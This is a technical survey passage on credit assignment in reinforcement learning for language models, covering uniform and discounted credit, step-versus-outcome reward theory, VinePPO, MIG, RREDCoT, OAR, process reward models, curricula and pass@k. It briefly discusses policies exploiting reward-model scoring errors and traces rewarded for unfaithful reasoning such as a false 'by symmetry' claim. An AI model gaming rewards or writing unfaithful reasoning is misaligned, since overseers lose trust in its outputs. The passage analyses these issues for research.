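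A small example shows how much noise accumulates when variance grows linearly with the number of choices. A model makes 1,001 yes-or-no choices, all governed by one parameter, the logit of "yes", which is set to even odds. Only the first choice affects the reward, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The derivative of each choice's log-probability is +0.5 or −0.5, and with a baseline of one half the advantage is also +0.5 or −0.5. The first choice contributes 0.25 to the gradient in every rollout. Each of the other 1,000 contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random. These contributions average zero, but their sum has a standard deviation of 7.9, more than thirty times the first choice's contribution. Averaging over 1,000 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.25, the same size as that contribution. If only the first choice received credit, a single rollout would give the 0.25 without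 any noise.

Real traces are less noisy than their length suggests, because the noise comes mainly from uncertain choices and the model is nearly certain of most tokens. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.999 add about as much variance to the gradient at their own logits as four choices between two equally likely tokens. This fits Zhang's observation that uniform credit works reasonably well for traces of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, where only a small share of the tokens are critical decisions.

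### Why discounting does not help

Reinforcement learning commonly discounts distant rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Feng's reasons for discounting are that it keeps the total reward finite, reduces variance and favours quick success. Variance falls because rewards that come long after an action add less noise to the credit it receives.

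Answer-only training provides a single reward at the end, so discounting gives a step less credit the further it is from the end. With γ = 0.9 per step, the four steps of the algebra trace would receive 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 before any baseline is subtracted. The slip would get more credit than the substitution only because it came later.

Discounting the reward by token is worse than giving every token equal credit. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token trace receives about 0.00004 of the reward, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin, which is often where it chooses a method. Moving γ closer to 1 fixes this but makes credit nearly uniform again. Discounting also favors shorter traces, even where the extra reasoning was useful. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.007 after 5,000.

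### When rewards for steps offer no large advantage

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, rewards for individual steps reduce the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor. This limits the large savings that the discussion above suggests. Their learner is given a fixed set of n traces of H steps each, sampled independently from one policy, and only the total reward of each trace. They assume that every step has a true reward, that these rewards add up to the total, and that the learner's set of candidate reward functions contains the true one.

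The method is simple. The learner chooses the candidate whose step rewards, when added up, best fit the observed totals. It uses this function to fill in step rewards for traces it held back, and passes the result to any algorithm that needs step rewards. When the learner uses the fitted rewards to estimate how well some new policy would do, the error is, with high probability and up to a constant, at most

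H^(3/2) × √( C log(M/δ) / n )

Here M is the number of candidate functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that generated the data does. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow with H³, so ten times as many steps may require a thousand times as many traces. This growth is steep, but it is polynomial in H rather than exponential.

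Surprisingly, this works even though errors on individual steps can cancel. A fitted function could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate another by 0.3, and still match the total. A new policy that took only the first of these steps would then look better than it is. The proof relies on traces that pass through the same state. Suppose two beginnings and two endings meet at one state, and the data contain all four combinations. If the errors nearly cancel in every combination, both beginnings must have nearly the same error, and so must both endings. The errors therefore also nearly cancel for a new policy that recombines these pieces.

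Crossing also keeps C small. Suppose there are 20 steps with two possible actions each, the actions in the data were chosen at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. If the state at each step doesn't depend on earlier actions, C is 2. Comparing whole traces instead would give 2^20, or about a million.

For a language model that writes token by token, the state is all the text so far, so two traces that differ in one early token never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing preference training, that coverage of states at the token level essentially becomes coverage of whole traces. In the example, C would rise from 2 to a million. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is then of little use for long traces, and so are guarantees for step rewards that depend on C. The theorem's guarantee would be more useful if different wordings of the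 same intermediate result counted as one state. Treating them that way may be a fair approximation in mathematics, but the theorem does not establish that it is.

The assumption about totals also matters because human marks for valid steps need not add up to the outcome reward. A trace with an invalid step can still earn full reward. The theorem is about how many examples a model needs to earn more reward, so it does not conflict with Uesato and colleagues' finding that keeping the reasoning correct required feedback on steps or a learned substitute for that feedback.

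Jia and colleagues also showed that rewarding each step with its advantage, under any fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged, but rewarding it with the value it leads to can make a worse policy look best. This is probably because the total value can grow with every added step. In the algebra trace, the advantages add up to 0.70 however many steps there are, but the values add up to 3.10, and ten idle steps at a value of 0.90 would add another 9.

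These results assume data from a fixed policy, whereas RLVR generates new rollouts as it goes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that explores. With a similar bound on coverage, outcome rewards again require only about H times as many attempts as step rewards. But the paper also shows that the gap can be large even when traces are short. In two-step problems constructed for the paper, the number of attempts required grows with d² under step rewards but exponentially with d under outcome rewards, where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function.

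*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result for a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each question has exactly one correct sequence of N tokens, each chosen from k options. If the starting model has almost no chance of producing that sequence, outcome rewards may require about k^N checks in the worst case, while a reward that confirms each correct token needs about N × k. With 10 options and 20 tokens, that is 10^20 checks compared with 200.

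The two results concern different tasks. Jia and colleagues show that a learner can work out what earns reward from total rewards alone, if its data cover the good behaviour. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the attempts needed to find a rewarded sequence, and point out that a learned reward model does not remove the need for these attempts. Finding a reward is harder in their setting than in RLVR, which accepts any trace that leads to the right answer. For a model that already succeeds fairly often, neither result implies an exponential penalty for using only outcome rewards.

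### Why agents make it harder

An agent is a model that works in turns. It calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result and decides what to do next. Often the only reward is for completing the whole task. Zhang gives typical sizes:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
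| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |

With uniform credit, if a wrong tool call on turn 3 makes an attempt fail, training also lowers the probability of dozens of sensible actions after it. Turns also differ far more in importance than lines of algebra do. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while a clumsily formatted message usually changes nothing, yet both get the same advantage. Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal for each action roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise, but says elsewhere that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. The second claim is more convincing, because the variance also depends on the covariances and on how many choices were open.

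Training over many steps can still succeed with uniform credit. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes an agent that reads a very long document in pieces, updating a written memory and a plan after each one. Every memory update and plan receives the same advantage, based mainly on whether the final answer is correct. On tasks of 1 to 4 million tokens, the trained agent scored 9.48 points higher than the same agent setup with the original model. The training also used new data and other changes to the algorithm, so the gain does not isolate the effect of uniform credit. But Zhang cites experiments in which other agents trained on one reward per task fell into repetitive, safe behaviour.

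Assigning credit to parts of a trace is also harder for agents. In a mathematics problem, one can estimate the value of a prefix by feeding the text back to the model and sampling several continuations. Doing this halfway through an agent's task requires restoring files, databases and web pages to their state at that point, and a live website may have changed since. Single turns are hard to judge too, because a search that finds nothing may still have been the best choice given what the agent knew.

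The text may not contain enough information to show which actions earned the reward. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical records of text, actions and rewards. In one, an action raises the average reward by half a point compared with the alternative, and in the other it lowers it by the same amount. The difference comes from a hidden state that influenced both the action and the result. This is a problem for methods that infer credit from old logs. But when the agent's own policy samples each action based only on the visible text, a hidden state can influence the choice only through that text, so uniform credit remains right on average. It needs many more attempts, though, and each attempt now means running a whole task.

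## Can credit be assigned more finely without marking every step by hand?

Marking steps by hand was already laborious for the grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, and harder problems need more skilled annotators. Researchers have therefore tried to compute finer credit automatically, using a second network, extra rollouts or the model's own probabilities.

### How well the critic predicts

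PPO's critic, which predicts the final reward from each prefix, usually starts as a copy of the policy that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. If 80% of the traces that pass through similar algebra end in a correct answer, the best prediction for a prefix ending in that algebra is 0.80, which is the prefix's value. A critic can therefore learn values from final rewards alone, as long as what it learns on one trace carries over to others.

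Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested how accurately the critic predicts the value of a partial solution. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and computed a reference value for each prefix by sampling 256 continuations from it. The critic accounted for 70–90% of the variance in these values across their tasks, but the share of its predictions within 0.05 of the reference value started low and reached only about 65%. For most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

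These results are compatible because much of the variance in value probably lies between easy and hard questions, whereas choosing a step depends on small differences within one question. The critic's errors also grew as the trace went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorizes early prefixes, which resemble its training data, and generalizes poorly to the more varied text that follows.

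PPO worked best in these experiments with λ = 1, where a token's advantage is the final reward minus the predicted value just before the token. With this setting, even a perfect critic would give the sign slip in the previous section's algebra trace an advantage of 1 − 0.80 = +0.20. To get the slip's true advantage of −0.40, the algorithm has to compare the values before and after it.

### Restarting from the middle of a trace

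VinePPO drops the critic. It estimates the value of each prefix by sampling nine continuations from it and taking the share that end correctly. Every token in a step receives credit equal to the change in this estimate from the start of the step to its end. The model does not train on the continuations.

A ten-step trace has ten prefixes to evaluate: the question alone, and the trace up to the end of each of the first nine steps. The value after the tenth step is the final reward. Nine restarts from each prefix add 90 rollouts for one trace, or 720 for a group of eight. If each continuation is as long as the remainder of the original trace, the 90 rollouts take about as much generation as 50 full traces.

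The measured slowdown was much smaller, partly because generation is fast compared with training and the responses were at most 1,024 tokens long. On MATH, an average VinePPO training step took 583 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 312 for PPO. With the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath, it took 380 seconds, compared with 80 for PPO. VinePPO saves the 112 GB of memory that a critic for the larger model needs.

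Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and GSM8K with both models, by a wider margin on MATH. With the larger model, PPO scored 42.8% on MATH, and VinePPO matched PPO's peak with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about 1.5 times less time. With the smaller model, VinePPO reportedly needed nine times fewer updates and three times less time, although the average step times suggest a time saving closer to 1.9 times. Raising the number of restarts from one to three to nine improved the smaller model's accuracy and shortened the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

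With nine restarts, the standard error can reach 0.17 for a value and 0.24 for a step's advantage. Many individual credits are therefore unreliable, though they are right on average. In one of the paper's examples, the model combines (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 into a single fraction. Rewriting 2 × 7 as 14 received −0.3, and the next line, equally routine, received +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. Sampling noise could explain part of the difference, but the wording of a routine line may also change what the model does next.

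Restarts take much more computation when traces are long. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, used 100 GPU-hours to estimate values this way for 30 AIME questions, with at most 40 segments per trace. Cutting the continuations short would save computation, but they found that it loses many that would have reached the right answer, so the estimated values are too low.

### Using the model's own probabilities

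An approach that needs less compute is to calculate the probability the model assigns to the reference answer directly after a prefix, as JEPO does after the whole trace. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability to compute a reward called marginal information gain (MIG).

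The model has to number its steps. After step k, the software computes ℓ(k), the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, given the question and the steps so far. It also keeps track of the highest score reached before that step, including ℓ(0), the score for the question alone. The gain from step k is

g(k) = max( 0, ℓ(k) − highest earlier ℓ )

The table applies this to the algebra trace, with invented probabilities for the reference answer, 5. Before the first step, the probability is 0.10.

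| Step | Probability of 5 after the step | Change in probability | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes 10 − x for y | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.69 |
| Slips on a sign and gets x = 15 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Finds the slip and gets 3x = 15 | 0.80 | +0.78 | 1.39 |

The last gain is log 0.80 − log 0.20, because 0.20 was the highest earlier probability. If the gain were measured from 0.02, the probability after the mistake, it would be 3.69, and the model could earn reward by making mistakes and correcting them. Under the rule, the gains add up to log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08, whether or not the model makes and corrects a mistake along the way.

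By default, however, the method gives every token in a trace the same advantage, which it computes by adding up these gains and comparing the total with those of the other rollouts in the group. If the group's mean is 1.2 and its standard deviation 0.8, every token receives +1.1, including those in the slip. MIG therefore ranks whole traces, which is useful when all eight answers are wrong and GRPO would provide no training signal. Its weight in the training objective is 0.01, compared with 1 for the usual reward for a correct answer and format. A small additional term trains the model to imitate its own correct traces.

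With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 83.2% on GSM8K and 60.5% on MATH, compared with 81.0% and 58.0% for GRPO. In a separate experiment with broader training data, it averaged 65.1% on four text benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for outcome rewards. MIG with only a format reward averaged 63.0%, so it did not replace the reward for correct answers. A variant that assigned credit to individual steps scored 64.4%, compared with 64.9% for the matching version that spread it evenly. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. MIG's probes slowed each update by 7%.

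The main weakness of such probes is that they measure the chance of answering correctly now, whereas the value of a prefix is the chance of answering correctly after more reasoning. In the algebra trace, the substitution raises the value from 0.30 to 0.80 but raises the probability of answering correctly right away only from 0.10 to 0.20. Preparatory steps may therefore get too little credit, and a guess stated early may get too much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step can get credit if it makes the reference answer more likely, and that longer traces have more chances to set a new maximum by luck.

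RREDCoT also probes for the reference answer, but it counts falls in the answer's probability as well as rises, as in the table's third column. To credit preparatory steps, it adds the change in the probability of a complete reference solution. It then uses both changes to divide the rollout's reward among segments of the trace, so the slip can receive negative credit even in a successful rollout.

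Ielanskyi and colleagues concede that their estimates could be meaningless when the model solves a problem by a different route from the reference solution. In failed rollouts, dividing a negative advantage in proportion to progress towards the right answer gives the most helpful steps the largest penalty. A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by measuring progress towards the answer the model actually gave.

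With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and traces of up to 25,000 tokens, RREDCoT scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 85.0% for GRPO. It also did better on AIME 2026 (47.5% against 44.2%), but slightly worse on AIME 2025 (58.3% against 60.0%). Each AIME score comes from eight attempts at 30 questions, so the gain on AIME 2024 is 14 more correct answers in 240 attempts. Training with the redistribution took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as training without it.

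*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAR, a method that gives more of a rollout's advantage to the tokens that most influence the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. The other tokens receive less, so the total is unchanged. To measure a token's influence, OAR blanks it out and computes the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after. A faster version adds a little noise to the tokens' numerical representations and estimates every token's influence in a single backward pass. The full version makes updates 4.2 times slower, and the faster one makes them 1.4 times slower.

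In the algebra trace, blanking out "x = 15" might hardly affect the answer, because the model corrects it later. The mistake would then receive little credit. OAR changes only the size of each token's advantage, so it could not make that credit negative in a successful rollout.

Li and colleagues checked the influence scores by replacing single tokens with the model's second choice and letting it finish the trace. Some replacements changed whether the answer was correct, and OAR identified more of these tokens than a method based on the model's uncertainty at each token. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average of eight scores on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.3 for GRPO, 53.2 for the fast version of OAR and 53.7 for the full version. Random weights gave 51.1, so the improvement did not come from uneven credit alone.

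The gain depended on the settings, though. With a low threshold for boosting tokens, the fast version scored 78.1% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With a higher threshold it scored 74.2%, below GRPO's 75.8%. Boosting influential tokens without suppressing the others made training unstable and gave a score of 61.3%.

### Telling correct rollouts apart

GRPO gives all correct rollouts of a question the same advantage, even if one is a clear derivation and another a lucky guess. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, distinguish such rollouts by comparing each with an expert solution from the training data. Their gradient-aligned reward is based on the assumption that two texts that use the same reasoning would change the model's parameters in similar directions.

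Computing full gradients for every rollout would take too long, so the software uses only the model's output layer. At each token, it computes how a small change in the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the layer predicts the next token, would affect the log-probability of the text. It multiplies this gradient, entry by entry, by the hidden state, averages over the tokens and scales the result to length 1. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correct rollout then receives

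reward = 1 + 0.5 × max( 0, similarity − average similarity of the correct rollouts )

A wrong rollout gets no bonus. On six problems with several known methods, correct rollouts that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those that used another. The reward therefore favours the expert's method, whether or not it is better.

GRPO's normalization can greatly magnify this preference. If all eight rollouts are correct and four have each of these similarities, the average similarity is 0.29 and the rewards are 1.08 and 1. The standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.04, so normalization turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. Training would then discourage a valid alternative method as strongly as it encouraged the expert's. Zheng and colleagues prove that a correct rollout never loses reward, but its advantage can still be negative.

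Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on about 10,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The new reward improved on GRPO across competition benchmarks over ten runs and added less than 9% to training time. Each rollout still gets a single reward, so the method does not show which steps were good.

### Learned process reward models

Restarts can also replace annotators in labelling data for a process reward model, a network that learns to score steps. A step's soft label is the share of continuations from that step that succeed. A hard label counts the step as good if any continuation succeeds. The value after the sign slip is 0.40, so with nine continuations, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. The hard label will therefore almost always mark the mistake as good. Soft labels avoid this, but they measure the chance of success, not whether the step is valid.

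Once trained, the network can score a new step in a single pass, without new restarts for every trace. PPO's critic learns a similar quantity but keeps learning as the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues point out that process reward models typically learn from a fixed set of traces, and that the policy's output becomes less like those traces as training proceeds.

Optimizing against such a model also favours steps whose scores are too high. Suppose 16 candidate solutions are equally good, and the model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will overstate its candidate's quality by 0.18 on average. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because each update makes text with inflated scores more common. Jia and colleagues' result on advantages suggests rewarding the change in score instead. This removes the incentive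 to add idle steps, but the policy can still exploit scoring errors.

Wang and colleagues used an external process reward model to choose the best of 16 answers. On the four text benchmarks, the chosen answers averaged 77.5%, compared with 69.8% for a single answer from the original 7-billion-parameter model. On ChartQA, which tests questions about charts, the chosen answers scored 77.2%, while a single answer from the original model scored 86.3%. If the candidates came from that model, as seems likely, choosing by the reward model's score was worse than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues used the scores only to select among finished answers, but a policy trained on them would face the same errors.

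### Credit for an agent's turns

For an agent, credit assignment has to determine which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within it. Turn-level methods give each turn its own advantage, which all its tokens can share, so they address only the choice of turn. Zhang counts 56 methods that assign credit in language models, including 31 for agents or mixed settings and 21 for reasoning alone.

Zhang defines a turn's credit as the difference in average reward between the action taken and a specified alternative, starting from the same restored state and with the same later policy and verifier. In an invented example, a coding agent edits the wrong file on turn 3. The software restores the project to its state before the edit, then runs the task ten times with the edit and ten times with another action sampled from the model. Two runs succeed with the edit and five with the other action,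 so the estimated credit for the edit is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, with a standard error of about 0.2. A credit score means little unless the alternative is known. If the alternative here were to do nothing, and only one of ten such runs succeeded, the same edit would get 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1.

Comparing runs in this way takes a lot of computation. Zhang cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Restarting nine times before every turn would require 576 partial attempts and about 38 million tokens to assign credit in a single attempt. The restored state may also be inexact, because feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the exact internal state it had while generating. Zhang cites evidence that this can add noise to credit estimates.

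A critic or a judge model can estimate each step's credit from the record of an attempt, without rerunning the agent. Zhang treats such estimates as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations or interventions. For example, a judge may correctly label a search as sensible, but that label doesn't show whether the search improved this agent's chance of finishing the task.

### Do the gains hold at equal compute?

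Finer credit is worthwhile only if it beats uniform credit with more rollouts at the same compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues provide good evidence that VinePPO beats PPO, because they timed both on the same hardware and kept settings tuned for PPO. When they compared VinePPO with GRPO and RLOO, they matched the number of training traces but did not count the restarts. In the ten-step example, eight traces with restarts take about as much generation as 400 ordinary rollouts, while GRPO had only eight rollouts per question.

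RREDCoT uses up to twice as much compute and OAR has slower updates, but their scores don't adjust for these differences. Extra compute matters less for MIG and gradient-aligned rewards, which add less than 10%. MIG's comparisons rest on single runs, and its full method also trains the model to imitate correct traces. Zheng and colleagues gave all methods the same compute budget, but their reward uses expert solutions that GRPO never sees. Training the GRPO model to imitate those solutions as well would show how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment and how much from the extra information.

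Assigning credit more finely therefore probably saves time compared with PPO on short mathematical traces. It is still unclear whether it beats GRPO at equal compute on traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

None of these methods rewards a trace for faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model recognizes the algebra problem and writes "by symmetry, x = 5", although the equations have no such symmetry. The reference answer becomes almost certain, so MIG gives the sentence a large gain, and nearly every restart from that point succeeds, so VinePPO gives it a large advantage. A valid derivation written afterwards would receive almost no credit. OAR comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because it tests whether tokens influence the answer. But a token can influence the answer even if the model did not reason as the text describes, and OAR uses that influence only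 to divide up the reward for a correct answer.

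## When can a reward for answers teach a model to reason?

Most of these methods, like uniform credit, depend on the model sometimes being right. If it answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. The other groups are entirely wrong and give GRPO no learning signal, so it takes about 1,000 rollouts of this question, on average, before the reward has any effect. A fairly competent model can be in this position. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average.

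Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the success rate s on a single question changes on average under GRPO, with a perfect verifier and a step size η:

ds/dt = η (s(1 − s))^(3/2)

If s is exactly zero, it stays there. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in practice s is never zero, but it can be so low that the effect is the same. By this formula, getting from 0.1% to 50% takes about 12 times as long as getting from 10% to 50%, and starting from one in a million takes about 375 times as long. Training with small groups would be slower still, because the formula gives a success at 0.1% a weight of about 32, but a lone success in a group of eight gets only 2.65.

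The model can instead start partway through a worked solution, as in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In the ten-step problem, a model that starts after nine correct steps succeeds half the time, so the reward can teach it the last step. It then starts after eight steps, and so on back to the beginning. The training needed grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. Accuracy dropped whenever the starting point moved, so the final method mixes starting points throughout training. With Llama 2 7B, it averaged 65.6% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.2% for SFT.

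This method needs a worked solution for every problem. Easy problems can do a similar job with only their answers.

### A task that needs a trace

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) worked out when easy problems determine whether a model learns to reason, using a task simple enough for proofs. The input describes two separate chains of numbers, such as 3→8→1→6→10 and 7→2→9→4→5, by listing their eight arrows in any order, and then gives a starting number, such as 8. The model has to name the last number in the starting number's chain, which here is 10. It writes one number at a time, and the rollout stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, so a blind guess succeeds half the time.

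Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot always solve this task in one step, because it does only a limited amount of sequential computation before each token. A model that could do so could also multiply long sequences of permutations of five objects, which most theorists believe is impossible for circuits of fixed depth. So for any number of layers, there are chains on which one-step accuracy stays below 100% by a fixed margin. Adding a fixed number of intermediate tokens does not help, but a single layer is enough if the trace can grow with the chain.

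Many different traces earn the reward. The most efficient one follows the arrows from 8 and writes 1, 6, 10. A model that usually steps backwards, sometimes steps forwards and almost never changes chain can also reach 10, by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to land there. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that such a model can earn almost full reward with traces of any length, so the reward alone does not determine which method training will produce.

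### Training with and without easy examples

In this task, an example is easy if it starts near the end of its chain. The positive theorem covers training data in which some share c of the examples start within a few steps of the end, and all the others start much further back. Training then reaches the efficient method in a time that grows at most in proportion to

n² / (c ε²)

where n is the length of each chain and ε is the error allowed per step. Doubling the chain length multiplies this bound by four, and halving the share of easy examples doubles it. Afterwards the model steps forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε at every point, even from distances it never saw in training. With ε at 1%, it would complete a 50-step walk without a wrong step at least 60% of the time.

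The negative theorem covers data in which every example starts farther from the end of the chain than a fixed fraction of the chain's length. The probabilities of the model's traces then stay almost exactly at their initial values for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose that at each step the policy follows the arrow with probability f and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. Starting d steps from the end, its success rate is

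(1 + f^d) / 2

With f at 0.5, the policy succeeds 75% of the time from one step away and 50.003% of the time from 14 steps away. Increasing f to 0.51 raises the first rate by half a percentage point and the second by less than a thousandth of a point. On long examples, the policy earns the reward about half the time, but hardly any of that reward depends on following the arrows.

More rollouts would eventually help with an all-wrong group at a success rate of 0.1%, but they would not remove this barrier, because the negative theorem already assumes the exact average gradient. Easy examples do remove it. The same parameters control the step from every position, so a model that learns to follow arrows near the end also learns to follow them elsewhere.

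The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The model is a one-layer transformer whose attention omits the usual softmax. It writes only numbers from the chains and never writes the same number twice in a row. Training adjusts only the attention matrix, in continuous time, from a starting point that treats all the numbers alike. The model must also start with some chance of switching chains and with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards, which stands in for pretraining. The theorem therefore describes how training amplifies a weak existing tendency.

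Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of these conditions in experiments. They trained both the attention matrix and the output weights with REINFORCE, starting from small random values. With chains of 12 numbers, a model trained only on examples up to four steps from the end solved every test example up to 11 steps from the end. It always did so by following the arrows.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a harder task. Each problem has 15 variables, all equal to 0 or 1, and a shuffled list of equations such as x12 = x2 + x15 + 1, where an even sum counts as 0 and an odd sum as 1. The model has to find the value of one variable, and the problem is harder when a longer chain of equations leads to it. Hard-15 contains only problems with the longest chains, Mixed-15 contains all lengths in equal shares, and Mixed-10 leaves out the hardest problems. The table shows accuracy on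 1,000 Hard-15 test problems after 800 updates, including a repeat with Llama.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-15 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Mixed-15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Mixed-10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Every answer is 0 or 1, so the Hard-15 scores are close to chance. Eight random guesses are all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time, so GRPO had non-zero advantages in nearly every group. As in the simplified model, these advantages apparently had little to do with the reasoning.

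Mixed training also offers more variety, which could have explained the gain. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen twice, each time on three levels of difficulty. Training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%, so variety alone was not enough. The theory implies that easy examples are sufficient on their own, but language models trained only on very simple problems failed on the hard ones.

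The test of which method the model had learned used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. Of 100 correct solutions from the trained model, GPT-5.1 classified 98 as following the expected algorithm, which works back from the target to a known value and then computes forwards. This is good evidence that the traces were orderly, but without the same count for the untrained model, it is hard to tell how much of that order came from training.

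### How easy problems open up harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens between the easiest and the hardest problems. In its task, the model receives a starting state and a list of L operations, and must compute the final state. The model can already carry out any single operation, so training only has to teach it which one to apply next. A wrong path almost never ends in the right state, so guessing earns almost no reward, unlike in the two-chain task.

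They proved that REINFORCE can learn short problems of this kind, but that beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. SFT can learn longer problems because worked solutions give feedback on every step. Reinforcement learning can also learn them if the training data include a suitable range of lengths. The model then learns the problems roughly in order of difficulty, even though they weren't presented in that order, which Huang and colleagues call an implicit curriculum.

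Training can stall if the gaps between difficulty levels are too large. If every step uses the same skill and errors are independent, a model that solves a problem with probability P solves one R times as long with probability P^R. When it solves the short problem half the time, it solves one twice as long 25% of the time, and one twenty times as long about once in a million attempts. The model learns less from the short problem as its success rate approaches 100%, because few failures remain. Well before then, it can start learning from a problem twice as long. But its success rate on a problem twenty times as long reaches 1% only when its success rate on the short one is about 80%, and a long plateau is likely until then.

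Huang and colleagues trained models to multiply two N-digit numbers. When the values of N were closely spaced, the model progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones. When they were widely spaced, accuracy on the longer numbers either stayed flat for a long time before jumping or never improved.

This analysis explains how a model can learn to combine skills it already has. It does not show whether the reward can teach the model reasoning that it could not have produced before reinforcement learning.

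### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers usually study this question with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each question k times, and the question counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two questions. The base model answers question A correctly 30% of the time and question B 2% of the time. After training, it answers A correctly 90% of the time, but B only 0.01% of the time.

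| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who asks once. With many attempts the base model wins, because it can still solve B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and of other models on programming and visual problems. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models had higher pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead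 at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces that reached correct answers on GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

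They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's traces under the base model. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens higher probabilities, and is 2 when the geometric mean of those probabilities is one half. The trained model's traces had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own traces, so the base model was already quite likely to write such text. This comparison used only two AIME problems, with 16 traces from each model for each problem.

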